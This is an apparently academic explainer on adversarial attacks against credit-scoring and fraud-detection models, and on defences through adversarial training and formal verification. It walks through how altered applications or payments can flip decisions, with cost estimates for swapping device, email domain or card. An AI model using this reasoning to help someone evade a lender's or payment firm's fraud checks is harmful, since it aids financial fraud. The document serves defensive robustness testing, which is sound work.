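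Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues had earlier tried this kind of search with a major bank, in their 2020 study *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. According to a 2021 paper by Simonetto and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 study, the method produced feasible applications but would have needed drastic changes to work in other domains. They also credit the 2020 study with observing that applicants influence some of a scoring model's inputs, while the lender computes many others from these using knowledge that outsiders lack. An applicant can therefore alter a form without knowing the exact inputs that the model will receive.

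### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

Evolutionary search is effective but slow. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) set out to improve the gradient search, C-PGD, and then combine it with evolutionary search. They suspected that C-PGD failed because it used a fixed schedule of step sizes, took no account of whether the loss was rising, didn't check the constraints between steps, and always started from the original row.

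Their replacement, CAPGD, starts with steps of twice the distance limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each step carries over part of the previous one, which helps the search move through regions where the loss is flat or uneven. After every step, CAPGD recalculates the features defined by a formula. It runs once from the original row and once from a random row within the distance limit.

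The full Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every application, then runs the evolutionary search, now called MOEVA, only on those where CAPGD failed. An attack counts as a success only if the final row satisfies all the constraints, changes the decision and stays within the distance limit.

The researchers tested five neural networks for tabular data on a credit-scoring dataset of 1.22 million Lending Club loans. They attacked only defaulted loans that the network had correctly flagged, so an attack succeeds when the network classifies a defaulted loan as good. The first four columns of figures give the network's default recall on the attacked sample, which is the percentage of defaulted loans it flags. The success rate, calculated from those figures, is the share of flagged loans that CAA flipped.

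| Network | Before attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA | CAA success rate (%) | Seconds, MOEVA | Seconds, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 89 | 124 | 83 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 96 | 49 | 13 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 19 | 60 | 57 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 99 | 68 | 23 |

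CAPGD alone took 1 to 5 seconds. CAA saves time on networks such as RLN, where CAPGD succeeds on most loans, but hardly any on STG, where most loans go on to the slow search, MOEVA. The two searches also fail on different loans. MOEVA alone would leave VIME with a recall of 24.1 per cent, and CAPGD alone would leave TabTransformer with 27.1 per cent, so using only one search would make some networks look much more robust than they are.

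The distance limit was generous, though. The researchers capped the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, at 0.5. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an attack can use the whole allowance on one feature and move it by half its range. For income in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, which reaches 8.7 million dollars, that would be a change of more than 4 million dollars. When the limit was halved to 0.25, recall was still only 0.0 per cent for RLN and 0.7 per cent for TabNet, but it was 23.8 per cent for TabTransformer. Euclidean distance does not show how many of the successful rows an actual applicant could have submitted without attracting attention, which a lender would want to know.

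### Attacks that have to pay

Kireev and colleagues, who limit an attack by cost instead of distance, put a price on each change. Changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ costs cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), and the cost c(x, x′) of an altered row is the sum over its features. A fraudster with a budget B looks for a row that satisfies

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ B.

One budget for all payments makes little sense, because a fraudster will spend more to get a large payment through. The researchers therefore define the utility of a successful attack as its gain minus its cost, and count the attack only if the utility reaches a margin τ:

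g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the alterations leave the gain unchanged, this is the same as giving each payment its own budget of g(x) − τ.

For the card-payment data, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing the device type at 10 cents, the email domain at 20 cents and the card type at 20 dollars, roughly the price of a card on a US darknet market. The fraudster gains the amount of the payment. Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 0.80, the system blocks anything above 0.50, and changing the device type lowers the score by 0.05, the email domain by 0.06 and the card type by 0.35. The two cheaper changes together lower the score only to 0.69, so the fraudster has to change the card type.

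| Payment | Cost of new card | Utility | Worth attacking at τ = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $20 | −$5 | No |
| $200 | $20 | $180 | Yes |
| $2,000 | $20 | $1,980 | Yes |

A test with a uniform budget of 10 dollars would find no successful attack on these payments, including the one for 2,000 dollars. With a budget of 30 dollars, the test would count all three as successfully attacked, although the attacker would lose money on the smallest.

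The answer depends heavily on the assumed costs. If the fraudster can use the same card for ten payments, the card's cost falls to 2 dollars per payment and the 15-dollar payment becomes worth attacking. However, the bank needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, a system that is robust against an adversary with low costs is also robust against one with higher costs.

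The search for attacks treats every feasible row as a point in a network and links rows that differ in one feature. It repeatedly makes the change that moves the model's score the most per dollar. It needs no gradients, and against a neural network it succeeded more often and at lower cost than an adapted version of PGD.

With a budget of 10 dollars, the search succeeded on an average of 45 per cent of correctly classified transactions across three types of model. A new card cost more than that, but changing the device and the email domain, for 30 cents in total, was enough. A budget of 30 dollars raised the success rate only to 57 per cent. Against an undefended TabNet, the average successful attack earned about 125 dollars. This figure depends on hypothetical costs and assumes that the fraudster keeps the whole payment.

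### What a failed search proves

Suppose the fraudster in the invented example has a budget of exactly 20 dollars. Per dollar, the new device lowers the fraud score by 0.5, the new email domain by 0.3 and the new card by less than 0.02. The search therefore changes the device first and then the email domain, which leaves 19.70 dollars, too little for the card. It stops without succeeding, although buying only the card would have worked, so a failed search does not prove that no successful attack exists within the budget.

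Kireev and colleagues' search usually finds an attack that costs close to the minimum. The median cost of its attacks equalled the minimum and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, but some cost over 100 times as much as the cheapest attack. A test with a fixed budget would wrongly pass a payment if the attack the search found exceeded the budget but the cheapest one did not.

A failed search proves robustness only if the method always finds a harmful input when one exists. FGSM on logistic regression over a plain box meets this condition, and so does trying every row in a finite perturbation set. If a fraudster could choose among 5 card types, 60 email domains and 3 devices, the bank could run all 900 combinations through the model. If a feature is continuous, searching every point on a grid does not rule out harmful values between the points.

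For large neural networks, analysts rarely have either option, so they must judge how good the search was. One warning sign is recall that rises when the perturbation set grows. The larger set contains every row of the smaller one, so the true worst case can only stay the same or get worse. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit for CAA from 1 to 5, STG's recall under attack rose from 38.5 to 48.9 per cent. The search had evidently become worse at finding failures, and STG's true worst-case recall at the larger limit is at most 38.5 per cent.

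Results that depend on the search's running time are equally suspect, because stopping early can make a vulnerable model look robust. On a dataset of botnet traffic, RLN flagged 94.0 per cent of attacks after 100 generations of evolutionary search, 24.1 per cent after 200 and none after 1,000.

One search method can miss a weakness that another finds. In the 2024 experiments, C-PGD did not flip any decisions by the five credit networks, while CAPGD cut RLN's recall from 68.3 to 0.2 per cent. This is partly because such tests count a row that breaks the rules as a failed attack. A search that handles the rules badly therefore makes the model look robust, so a test report should state how many of the search's final rows broke them.

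The search must also target the decision the firm actually makes. Cartella and colleagues first ran three standard attacks against a credit model that refused applications with a risk score above 0.192. The attack software used a threshold of 0.5, so it stopped at altered applications that the lender would still have refused, and every attack failed. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application. In one case, changing the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, which was low enough for approval.

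Attacks also differ in how much the simulated attacker knows. Simonetto and colleagues set out ten scenarios, from full access to the model, its training data and the rules, down to none of these. Cartella and colleagues tried a restricted attack on a fraud detection system in commercial use, with a substitute model to develop the altered transactions. The system accepted 6 of the 44 altered transactions without human review. This is serious for the operator, but the 38 rejections are weak evidence of robustness because the researchers did not use the system itself to guide their search. A bank testing its own model has full access, so it has little reason to simulate only a less informed attacker.

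Even a search that passes these checks can miss failures, and a longer run may not find them. Extending the evolutionary stage from 100 to 1,000 generations left STG's recall on the credit data at 53.6 per cent, but BF*, a slower graph search, lowered it to 53.0 per cent. BF* took 191 seconds, compared with 57 for CAA.

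## Adversarial training of credit and fraud models

Adversarial training runs the search for harmful inputs during training, so that the model's parameters adjust to the failures the search finds. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on past loans as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each loan's loss with the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set:

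minimise over θ the average of max { ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) : x′ in P(x) }.

Researchers call the adversarial training objective min-max because the inner part maximizes the model's loss and the outer part minimizes it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed using projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner part and ordinary gradient steps for the outer part.

### One training step

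Each training step takes a small batch of loans, searches for a harmful version of each, and changes the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. In the three-feature scorecard, suppose the refused applicant at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) would default. With ε = 0.05, the search returns (0.45, 0.45, 0.25), where the score is 0.025, the predicted probability of repayment is 0.506 and the loss is 0.71.

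For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (σ(z) − y) × x′, which here is 0.506 × (0.45, 0.45, 0.25). The gradient with respect to the constant is 0.506. With a step size of 0.1, the scorecard becomes

z = −0.351 + 1.977 × income − 1.023 × debt ratio − 0.513 × card utilisation.

The altered application now scores about −0.05, so the lender refuses it. No weight has changed sign, so this is still the most favourable row in the box, and the lender refuses every other row in it too. But the same step also lowers the scores of other borrowers. One at (0.50, 0.50, 0.30) scored 0.05 before the step and would have got the loan, but now scores about −0.03. In a real batch, the rows of borrowers who repaid would push the weights the other way, and the final weights would balance the two effects.

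The gradient calculation treats the altered row as fixed, although changing the weights could also change which row is worst. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* justifies this with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at a true worst-case row gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not guarantee this if the search stops before reaching the worst case.

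For a linear model and a plain box, the worst case reduces every borrower's margin by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is 0.175 on the original scorecard. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with that amount subtracted from each margin. Training can lower the loss by separating good and bad borrowers more widely or by shrinking the weights.

### Fresh and stored alterations

The min-max objective requires a new search whenever the parameters change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, do this when training an image classifier. At every step they take 32 images, replace 16 with versions altered to fool the current network, and weight the altered images by 0.3 in the loss. They also found that a network trained at a single radius became robust only at that radius, so they recommend drawing the radius at random for each example.

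A method that needs less computation is to generate a batch of altered rows once, against an existing model, and add it to the training data. These rows target the old model's weaknesses. Suppose the old model relies entirely on stated income, so the search alters only income. Training on the stored rows may make the new model rely on the card balance instead. The new model then classifies every stored row correctly, but a new search would alter the card balance. A test on the stored rows would miss this weakness.

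### TRADES

The basic min-max objective has no separate term for accuracy on unaltered loans. TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adds one. It splits the robust error (one minus robust accuracy) into two parts. The natural error is the share of cases that the model misclassifies without any alteration, and the boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some allowed change. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 loans, the natural error is 18 per cent and the boundary error is between 12 and 21 per cent.

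The training objective has a term for each:

minimise over θ the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + β × max { KL(p_θ(x′) ‖ p_θ(x)) : x′ in P(x) }.

Here p_θ(x) is the model's predicted probability, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two predictions are. If a yes-or-no model predicts p on the original row and q on the altered one,

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

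For the refused applicant and the original scorecard, p is 0.463 and q is 0.506, so the divergence is 0.0038. The loss on the unaltered row is 0.621. The total is therefore 0.625 with β = 1 and 0.659 with β = 10.

The weight β controls the tradeoff between accuracy on unaltered loans and stable predictions. At β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. If β is extremely large, the loss is lowest when the model gives every borrower nearly the same probability, which makes the second term close to zero but leaves the lender unable to distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones. A lender would have to train at several values of β and compare default recall on unaltered and altered loans.

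*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes finding the altered row in practice by taking a few projected gradient steps on the KL term. This search does not use the true label y, which removes one source of misleading test results.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* (Kapdi, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, applies TRADES to fraud detection. Kapdi trained five types of model on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments, and tested them against ten types of attack. Performance collapsed under attack, and Kapdi reports that TRADES-style training significantly improved robustness. A single student project on one dataset is only modest support for using TRADES on fraud data. Two of the five model types, random forest and XGBoost, are built from decision trees, which TRADES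 in its usual form cannot train because it needs gradients.

### Attack propagation for tree models

Fraud detection systems often use tree ensembles, and their inputs create a further difficulty. A fraudster controls raw fields such as the amount, time and card, but the model also receives many features that the payment company calculates from them. Some are profiles, which summarise a group of payments, for example by counting those made with one card in the last 24 hours. If a search changed this count directly from 5 to 12, the fraudster could produce the resulting row only by rearranging several other payments.

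In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, alter only the raw fields and then work out how the calculated features would change. Some of the updates are exact. If a card's payments in the last hour total 1,200 and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. If the fraudster switches to a new card, the payment count resets to 1.

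Changing the time of a payment is harder because it changes which other payments fall inside each window, and an exact recalculation would slow down training. For large groups, such as all of a merchant's payments in the last month, the researchers looked up the average value of the profile at the new time. For small groups, they trained regression models to predict how a profile changes when a payment moves by one minute to one week. They discarded the profiles that these models predicted badly, without significantly reducing the fraud model's performance.

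The researchers interviewed domain experts to help set a cost for each change. The cost is 3 points for changing the network, 4 for the location, up to 18 for the time, up to 26 for the amount, 33 for a new card number, and 49 for a card with entirely different details. The search tries a range of values for every raw field, makes the best single change, and repeats this until it reaches the budget or finds no further improvement.

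Training starts with an ordinary ensemble built by gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The researchers then replace some of the frauds in the training data with altered versions, add more trees fitted to the new data, and run the attack again. They settled on altering 5 per cent of the frauds. The altered rows stay the same between attacks, so the procedure approximates min-max training in stages.

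The test drew on a private dataset of about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2 per cent were fraudulent. The main measure was partial AUC, which covers only thresholds that flag at most 1 per cent of legitimate payments. Without attacks, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and caught 58 per cent of frauds when it flagged 1 per cent of legitimate payments.

Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30 per cent. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than random guessing, while the adversarially trained models performed much better. On unaltered payments, the adversarially trained models scored 4 to 7 per cent lower than the ordinary model, with the largest loss after training on the strongest attacks. A loss of that size would reduce a partial AUC of 0.42 to between 0.39 and 0.40.

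Training on larger changes did not always make a model more robust. A model trained with a budget of 65 points was about as robust as one trained with 82, because both budgets allow the same types of change. A model trained with 30 points, too few for a new card, did better against small attacks. All these results depend on costs that Melo and colleagues call illustrative, and on searches that may have missed stronger attacks.

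### Transfer between attacks on credit models

A model trained on one kind of alteration may remain vulnerable to another. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested this on their 396,030 Lending Club loans with a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, a type of network that weighs features in relation to one another. They trained each model on clean data and then on five mixtures of 80 per cent clean and 20 per cent altered data. Four mixtures each used one alteration method, and the fifth combined all four. The researchers do not state whether they regenerated the altered loans during training.

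FGSM and PGD could move a feature by at most 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. DeepFool had no fixed distance limit. Salt-and-pepper noise, which stands for crude manipulation or data errors, moved some numerical features to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories. Only the six inputs that an applicant could plausibly manipulate were open to change. The transformer had these AUCs, averaged over five rounds of testing on different parts of the data:

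| Training data | Clean test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

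Training on FGSM did not protect against salt-and-pepper noise (AUC 0.858, versus 0.864 for the clean-trained transformer), and training on salt-and-pepper noise did not protect against FGSM. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that a defence tested against a single attack can create a false sense of security, and they recommend mixed training when a lender does not know what kind of manipulation to expect.

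They also report that protection transfers well between FGSM and PGD. This is weak evidence of general robustness, because the two attacks have almost the same effect. The transformer's results under the two attacks match to three decimal places in every row of the table.

Mixed training did less for the other two models. The neural network's AUC was 0.899 on clean data, 0.912 under FGSM and 0.867 under salt-and-pepper noise, where the clean-trained network had scored 0.855. For logistic regression, mixed training gave 0.900, 0.929 and 0.858, the last slightly below the clean-trained model's 0.861.

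### Checking the AUC of 0.980

The FGSM-trained transformer has an AUC of 0.980 on manipulated applications and 0.901 on honest ones. The higher figure can't be its worst-case AUC, because an adversary can always leave the application unchanged. At a budget of 0.1, the worst-case AUC is therefore at most 0.901. In their own tests, Melo and colleagues keep the score under attack at or below the clean score by using a search that never makes a fraud easier to detect.

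FGSM and PGD shift the alterable features by a fixed amount. Niewzwaag and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained model learns to recognise this shift, which makes altered defaults easier to separate from repaid loans. They regard the gain from DeepFool training, which uses smaller changes, as a genuine improvement in the decision boundary.

The study's tables suggest that the FGSM attack altered only defaulted loans, so that any sign of alteration revealed a default, although the study does not draw this inference. In cross-validation, the FGSM-trained transformer correctly classified 88.5 per cent of repaid loans in both the clean test and the FGSM test. This figure would almost certainly have changed if the attack had altered repaid loans. The study also describes versions of the attacks that push defaulted loans towards the "fully paid" class. In an average test round, the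 transformer flagged 14,156 loans as defaults in the clean test and 17,366 in the FGSM test. The reported precision implies that practically all of the 3,210 extra loans had defaulted.

The logistic regression results point to a second problem. An FGSM attack aimed at a linear model can only make defaults look safer to that model, so the share of defaults it catches cannot rise. But the FGSM-trained logistic regression caught 71.0 per cent of defaults in the clean test and 86.8 per cent in the FGSM test. The altered test loans must therefore have come from an attack on a different model, most likely the clean-trained one.

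If so, adversarial training must have reversed the sign of at least one weight in the logistic regression. For example, a higher stated income might now count slightly against an applicant. Someone attacking the trained model would then lower the stated income instead, which the study's test would not cover. A sound test would search for new alterations against each trained model, and keep the original application whenever an alteration made a default easier to catch.

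Kurakin and colleagues call a related effect "label leaking". Their FGSM-trained image classifiers were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, because the attack used the true label to make a simple, predictable change that the network could recognise. They found that the effect disappeared when the attack took many steps. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also states that it does not occur with PGD training. In the Lending Club study, however, the PGD-trained transformer scored 0.976 under PGD and 0.902 on clean data, probably because the label determined which loans were altered, so any recognisable alteration would reveal the label.

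*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking in image classifiers even when the attack did not use true labels, so hiding the label from the attack may not be enough to prevent it.

The salt-and-pepper results are more credible. The noise lowered recall on both repaid loans and defaults, so it evidently altered both groups, and no model scored higher under the noise than on clean data. Training on the noise raised the transformer's AUC under noise slightly, from 0.864 to 0.879, and mixed training raised it to 0.875.

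Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on loans from Prosper, another American lending platform. This dataset is much smaller, with about 3,900 loans in each test round, and the clean-trained models had AUCs of only 0.70 to 0.71. The neural network's results were:

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
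| With FGSM | 0.705 | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.697 |
| Mixed | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.759 | 0.691 |

The researchers take this as confirmation of their main findings, although the transformer gained much less than on Lending Club, reaching only 0.712 when trained and tested on FGSM. The neural network again scores higher under FGSM (0.811) than on clean data (0.705). The replication therefore repeats the flaw in the test as well as the pattern of results, and does not establish that the trained models are robust.

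In *FraudBench*, a benchmark with more realistic attacks, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on rows altered by CAPGD. They then tested the networks with a version of CAPGD that obeys the data rules they had encoded and leaves fixed fields unchanged. They measured PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) against recall. A random ranking scores about 0.20 on their Lending Club data, where 20 per cent of the loans defaulted.

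The undefended network scored 0.308 on clean loans and 0.105 under attack. The second score is about the lowest possible on these data, and means that the network ranked nearly every default as safer than nearly every repaid loan. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316. It also raised the score from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. On a fourth dataset, in which 0.17 per cent of payments were fraudulent, the score fell from 0.598 to 0.580, well within the variation between runs.

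On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the adversarially trained networks scored higher under attack than the undefended networks did on clean data (0.308 and 0.433). Adversarial training may have improved the networks generally, or the altered rows may have been easier to classify. The adversarially trained networks' scores on clean data would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison of defences does not include them.

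### The loss of default recall

Niewzwaag and colleagues find that adversarial training costs the two neural models little on clean data and sometimes improves their accuracy. Default recall gives a different picture:

| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy | Default recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean only | 0.823 | 0.758 | 0.904 |
| | With FGSM | 0.831 | 0.710 | 0.898 |
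| | Mixed | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.900 |
| Neural network | Clean only | 0.815 | 0.773 | 0.901 |
| | With FGSM | 0.848 | 0.684 | 0.897 |
| | Mixed | 0.834 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| Transformer | Clean only | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.905 |
| | With FGSM | 0.846 | 0.684 | 0.901 |
| | Mixed | 0.825 | 0.750 | 0.903 |

After FGSM training, the transformer's accuracy on clean loans rises from 0.824 to 0.846, but its default recall falls from 0.759 to 0.684. Each test round contains about 62,600 loans, about 12,300 of which defaulted. Based on the reported counts and precision, the FGSM-trained transformer misses about 900 more defaults than the clean-trained one but wrongly flags about 2,300 fewer good loans. Accuracy rises because it counts both errors equally, but the lender is worse off if a missed default costs more than about two and a half times the profit on a good loan.

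AUC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.901, which suggests that the transformer ranks borrowers almost as well as before but flags a loan only when the signs of risk are stronger. The lender might recover much of the lost recall by moving the threshold, but would then refuse more good borrowers. The flawed training data may explain the change. If the model has learned that alterations indicate default, it will rate an unaltered application as safer than it should.

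Mixed training lowered default recall on clean data by only 0.9 percentage points for the transformer, but by 5.4 points for the neural network. A lender should therefore compare its own model's default recall on clean data with and without mixed training before adopting it.

### Why adversarial training gives no certificate

During training, the search returns one altered row, whose loss is at most the true maximum over the perturbation set. Adversarial training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss itself can remain high at rows the search misses.

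Kurakin and colleagues' image classifier is an extreme example. After training on single-step attacks, it classified 73.9 per cent of images correctly under a single-step attack, but only 1.5 per cent under a multi-step attack with the same limit on changes to each pixel. The first result alone would have made the classifier look robust.

Even an exact search during training would cover only the borrowers in the training data, and would prove nothing about new applicants.

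The scorecard has a certificate after its training step, because adding up the absolute weights shows that no application in the box scores above about −0.05. But the same calculation would work just as well on a scorecard produced by ordinary training. For a neural network or a tree ensemble, a lender that wants a certificate has to run a separate proof method on the finished model.

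## Certificates from exact solvers and bounds

A proof can cover infinitely many altered applications because it works on whole regions of inputs instead of single rows. Tree ensembles suit this approach because their thresholds divide the inputs into boxes where the output is constant. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) describes three small trees that predict loan eligibility from income, race and age. The trees have 3, 4 and 2 paths, so they divide the inputs into at most 24 boxes, one for each combination of paths.

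In one combination, income is at least 300 and below 600, age is below 50, and race has one of two codes. The trees return 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72 there, and the logistic function turns the total of 2.27 into 0.91, an approval. If an applicant in this box is 40 with an income of 500, and the recorded income may be wrong by up to 90 and the age by up to 9 years, every altered row still lies in the box, so the model approves all of them. This gives a certificate without evaluating any altered rows. A larger perturbation set would reach into other boxes, and the proof would have to cover those too.

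### Exact solvers

The number of boxes can be enormous. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) counts 2^(d × B) combinations of paths for B trees of depth d. For 100 trees of depth 5, that number has 151 digits. A verifier can discard the many combinations that are impossible, such as those where one path requires an income below 300 and another requires an income above 300.

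A mixed-integer program avoids listing the combinations. Like the encoding for sensitivity verification, it uses yes-or-no variables for the thresholds, but it needs only one copy of them because the original application is fixed. Constraints keep these variables consistent, so that an income marked as below 0.3 is also marked as below 0.5. For an approved applicant, the solver looks for the allowed row with the smallest total score. If that total is above the cut-off, no allowed change leads to a refusal. Otherwise the solver returns an altered row that the model refuses.

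Logical solvers take the same problem written as a formula. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which deals with ground movement in earthquakes, turns each tree into nested if-then-else statements and adds up their results. A model with 100 trees of depth 5 can have up to 3,200 leaves, and the one in the paper has 2,380. To check robustness, the analyst adds a statement to the formula that the decision has changed. If the solver proves that no allowed input satisfies the combined formula, the decision is stable.

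Neural networks need a similar treatment. Many of them consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the switches do the work that thresholds do in a tree. Take an invented credit network with two inputs, a and b:

h₁ = max(0, a − b),

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1),

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.05.

The lender approves if y is above 0. An applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 has y = 0.25. If each input may be wrong by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

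To encode a unit h = max(0, v) whose input v lies between l and u, the program adds a variable s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u × s, h ≤ v − l × (1 − s).

In the example, a − b is at least 0.1, so the first unit is always on and only the second can switch. When the second unit is off, y equals a − b − 0.05, which reaches its minimum of 0.05 at a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. When the second unit is on, y equals 0.95 − 2b, which is at least 0.15. The true minimum of y is therefore 0.05, which certifies the approval.

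Exact solvers are sound, so they never issue a false certificate. They are also complete, so given enough time they certify every robust input and find a counterexample for every other input. An incomplete verifier can make a model look less secure than it is, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*.

Complete solvers can take a long time because each unit that can switch may double the number of cases, so a network with N such units can have 2^N cases. For tree ensembles, the robustness problem is NP-complete. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that a mixed-integer solver's running time grew exponentially with model size. Running times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees.

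Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The counts they report give these shares of images on which the verifier ran out of time:

| Network | Each pixel may move by 0.03 | Each pixel may move by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 units | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 layers of 256 units | 7% | 20% |
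| 6 layers of 256 units | 15% | 28% |

A larger perturbation set lets more units switch, so both the network and the set affect running time. If the solver times out, the input's robustness is undecided, and the input must not count towards certified accuracy.

Lenders with small networks can use existing verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using standard file formats for the networks and the properties to prove.

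### Interval bounds

A verifier can save time by computing a cautious estimate of the smallest score instead of the exact value. Interval propagation does this by passing a range, instead of a single number, through each step of the network. In the example:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| a + b − 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | −0.05 | 0.45 |

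The interval lower bound on y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂ minus 0.05, or 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.05. This is below 0, so it gives no certificate, although the true minimum is +0.05. The bound is too low because h₁ is lowest at a = 0.5 and h₂ is highest at a = 0.7, and no applicant has both values of a. Intervals record the range of each quantity but not how quantities that depend on the same input vary together. In a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

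Splitting the box recovers some of the lost connection. For a between 0.5 and 0.6, a + b − 1 is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. For a between 0.6 and 0.7, h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so y is also at least 0.05. Together, these two short calculations certify that y is at least 0.05 over the whole box, which a single calculation could not do. With 20 inputs, though, halving every range produces more than a million boxes, so a practical verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

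### Linear relaxations

Linear relaxations keep the inputs in the formulas. The exact graph of a ReLU unit has a bend at 0, and the relaxation replaces it with the triangle that the bend and a straight line above it enclose. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, give the three constraints for a unit whose input v lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ (u / (u − l)) × (v − l).

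For h₂, l is −0.3 and u is 0.1, so the upper line is h₂ ≤ 0.25 × (a + b − 0.7). The first unit is always on, so h₁ is exactly a − b. Putting both into the formula for y gives

y ≥ a − b − 0.25 × (a + b − 0.7) − 0.05 = 0.75a − 1.25b + 0.125.

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum lies at a corner of the box, as with the scorecard. This minimum, at a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, is 0.375 − 0.5 + 0.125 = 0. The bound has improved from −0.05 to 0, but approval requires a score above 0, so the bound still does not certify it. The remaining gap comes from the triangle, which allows h₂ to be as high as 0.05 at that corner, where its true value is 0.

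A verifier can close the gap by treating "h₂ is on" and "h₂ is off" as separate cases. Many complete verifiers start with a relaxation, stop if it gives a certificate, and otherwise split a unit this way and try again. Khedr and Shoukry's solver, PeregriNN, refines its approximation until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. In the worst case it has to check exponentially many cases, but often most units never need splitting.

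### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz bounds introduced with gradients also turn a margin into a safe radius. If y changes by at most L × ε whenever no input moves by more than ε, L is a Lipschitz constant and the decision cannot flip within

safe radius = |y| / L.

For the three-feature scorecard, L is 3.5 and the formula gives the same exact radius as before. For the network, the result depends on how carefully the analyst calculates L:

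| Method | L | Safe radius at (0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the limits of the two layers | 4 | 0.063 |
| Add the steepest slope in a to the steepest slope in b | 3 | 0.083 |
| Find the steepest total slope in any one linear region | 2 | 0.125 |

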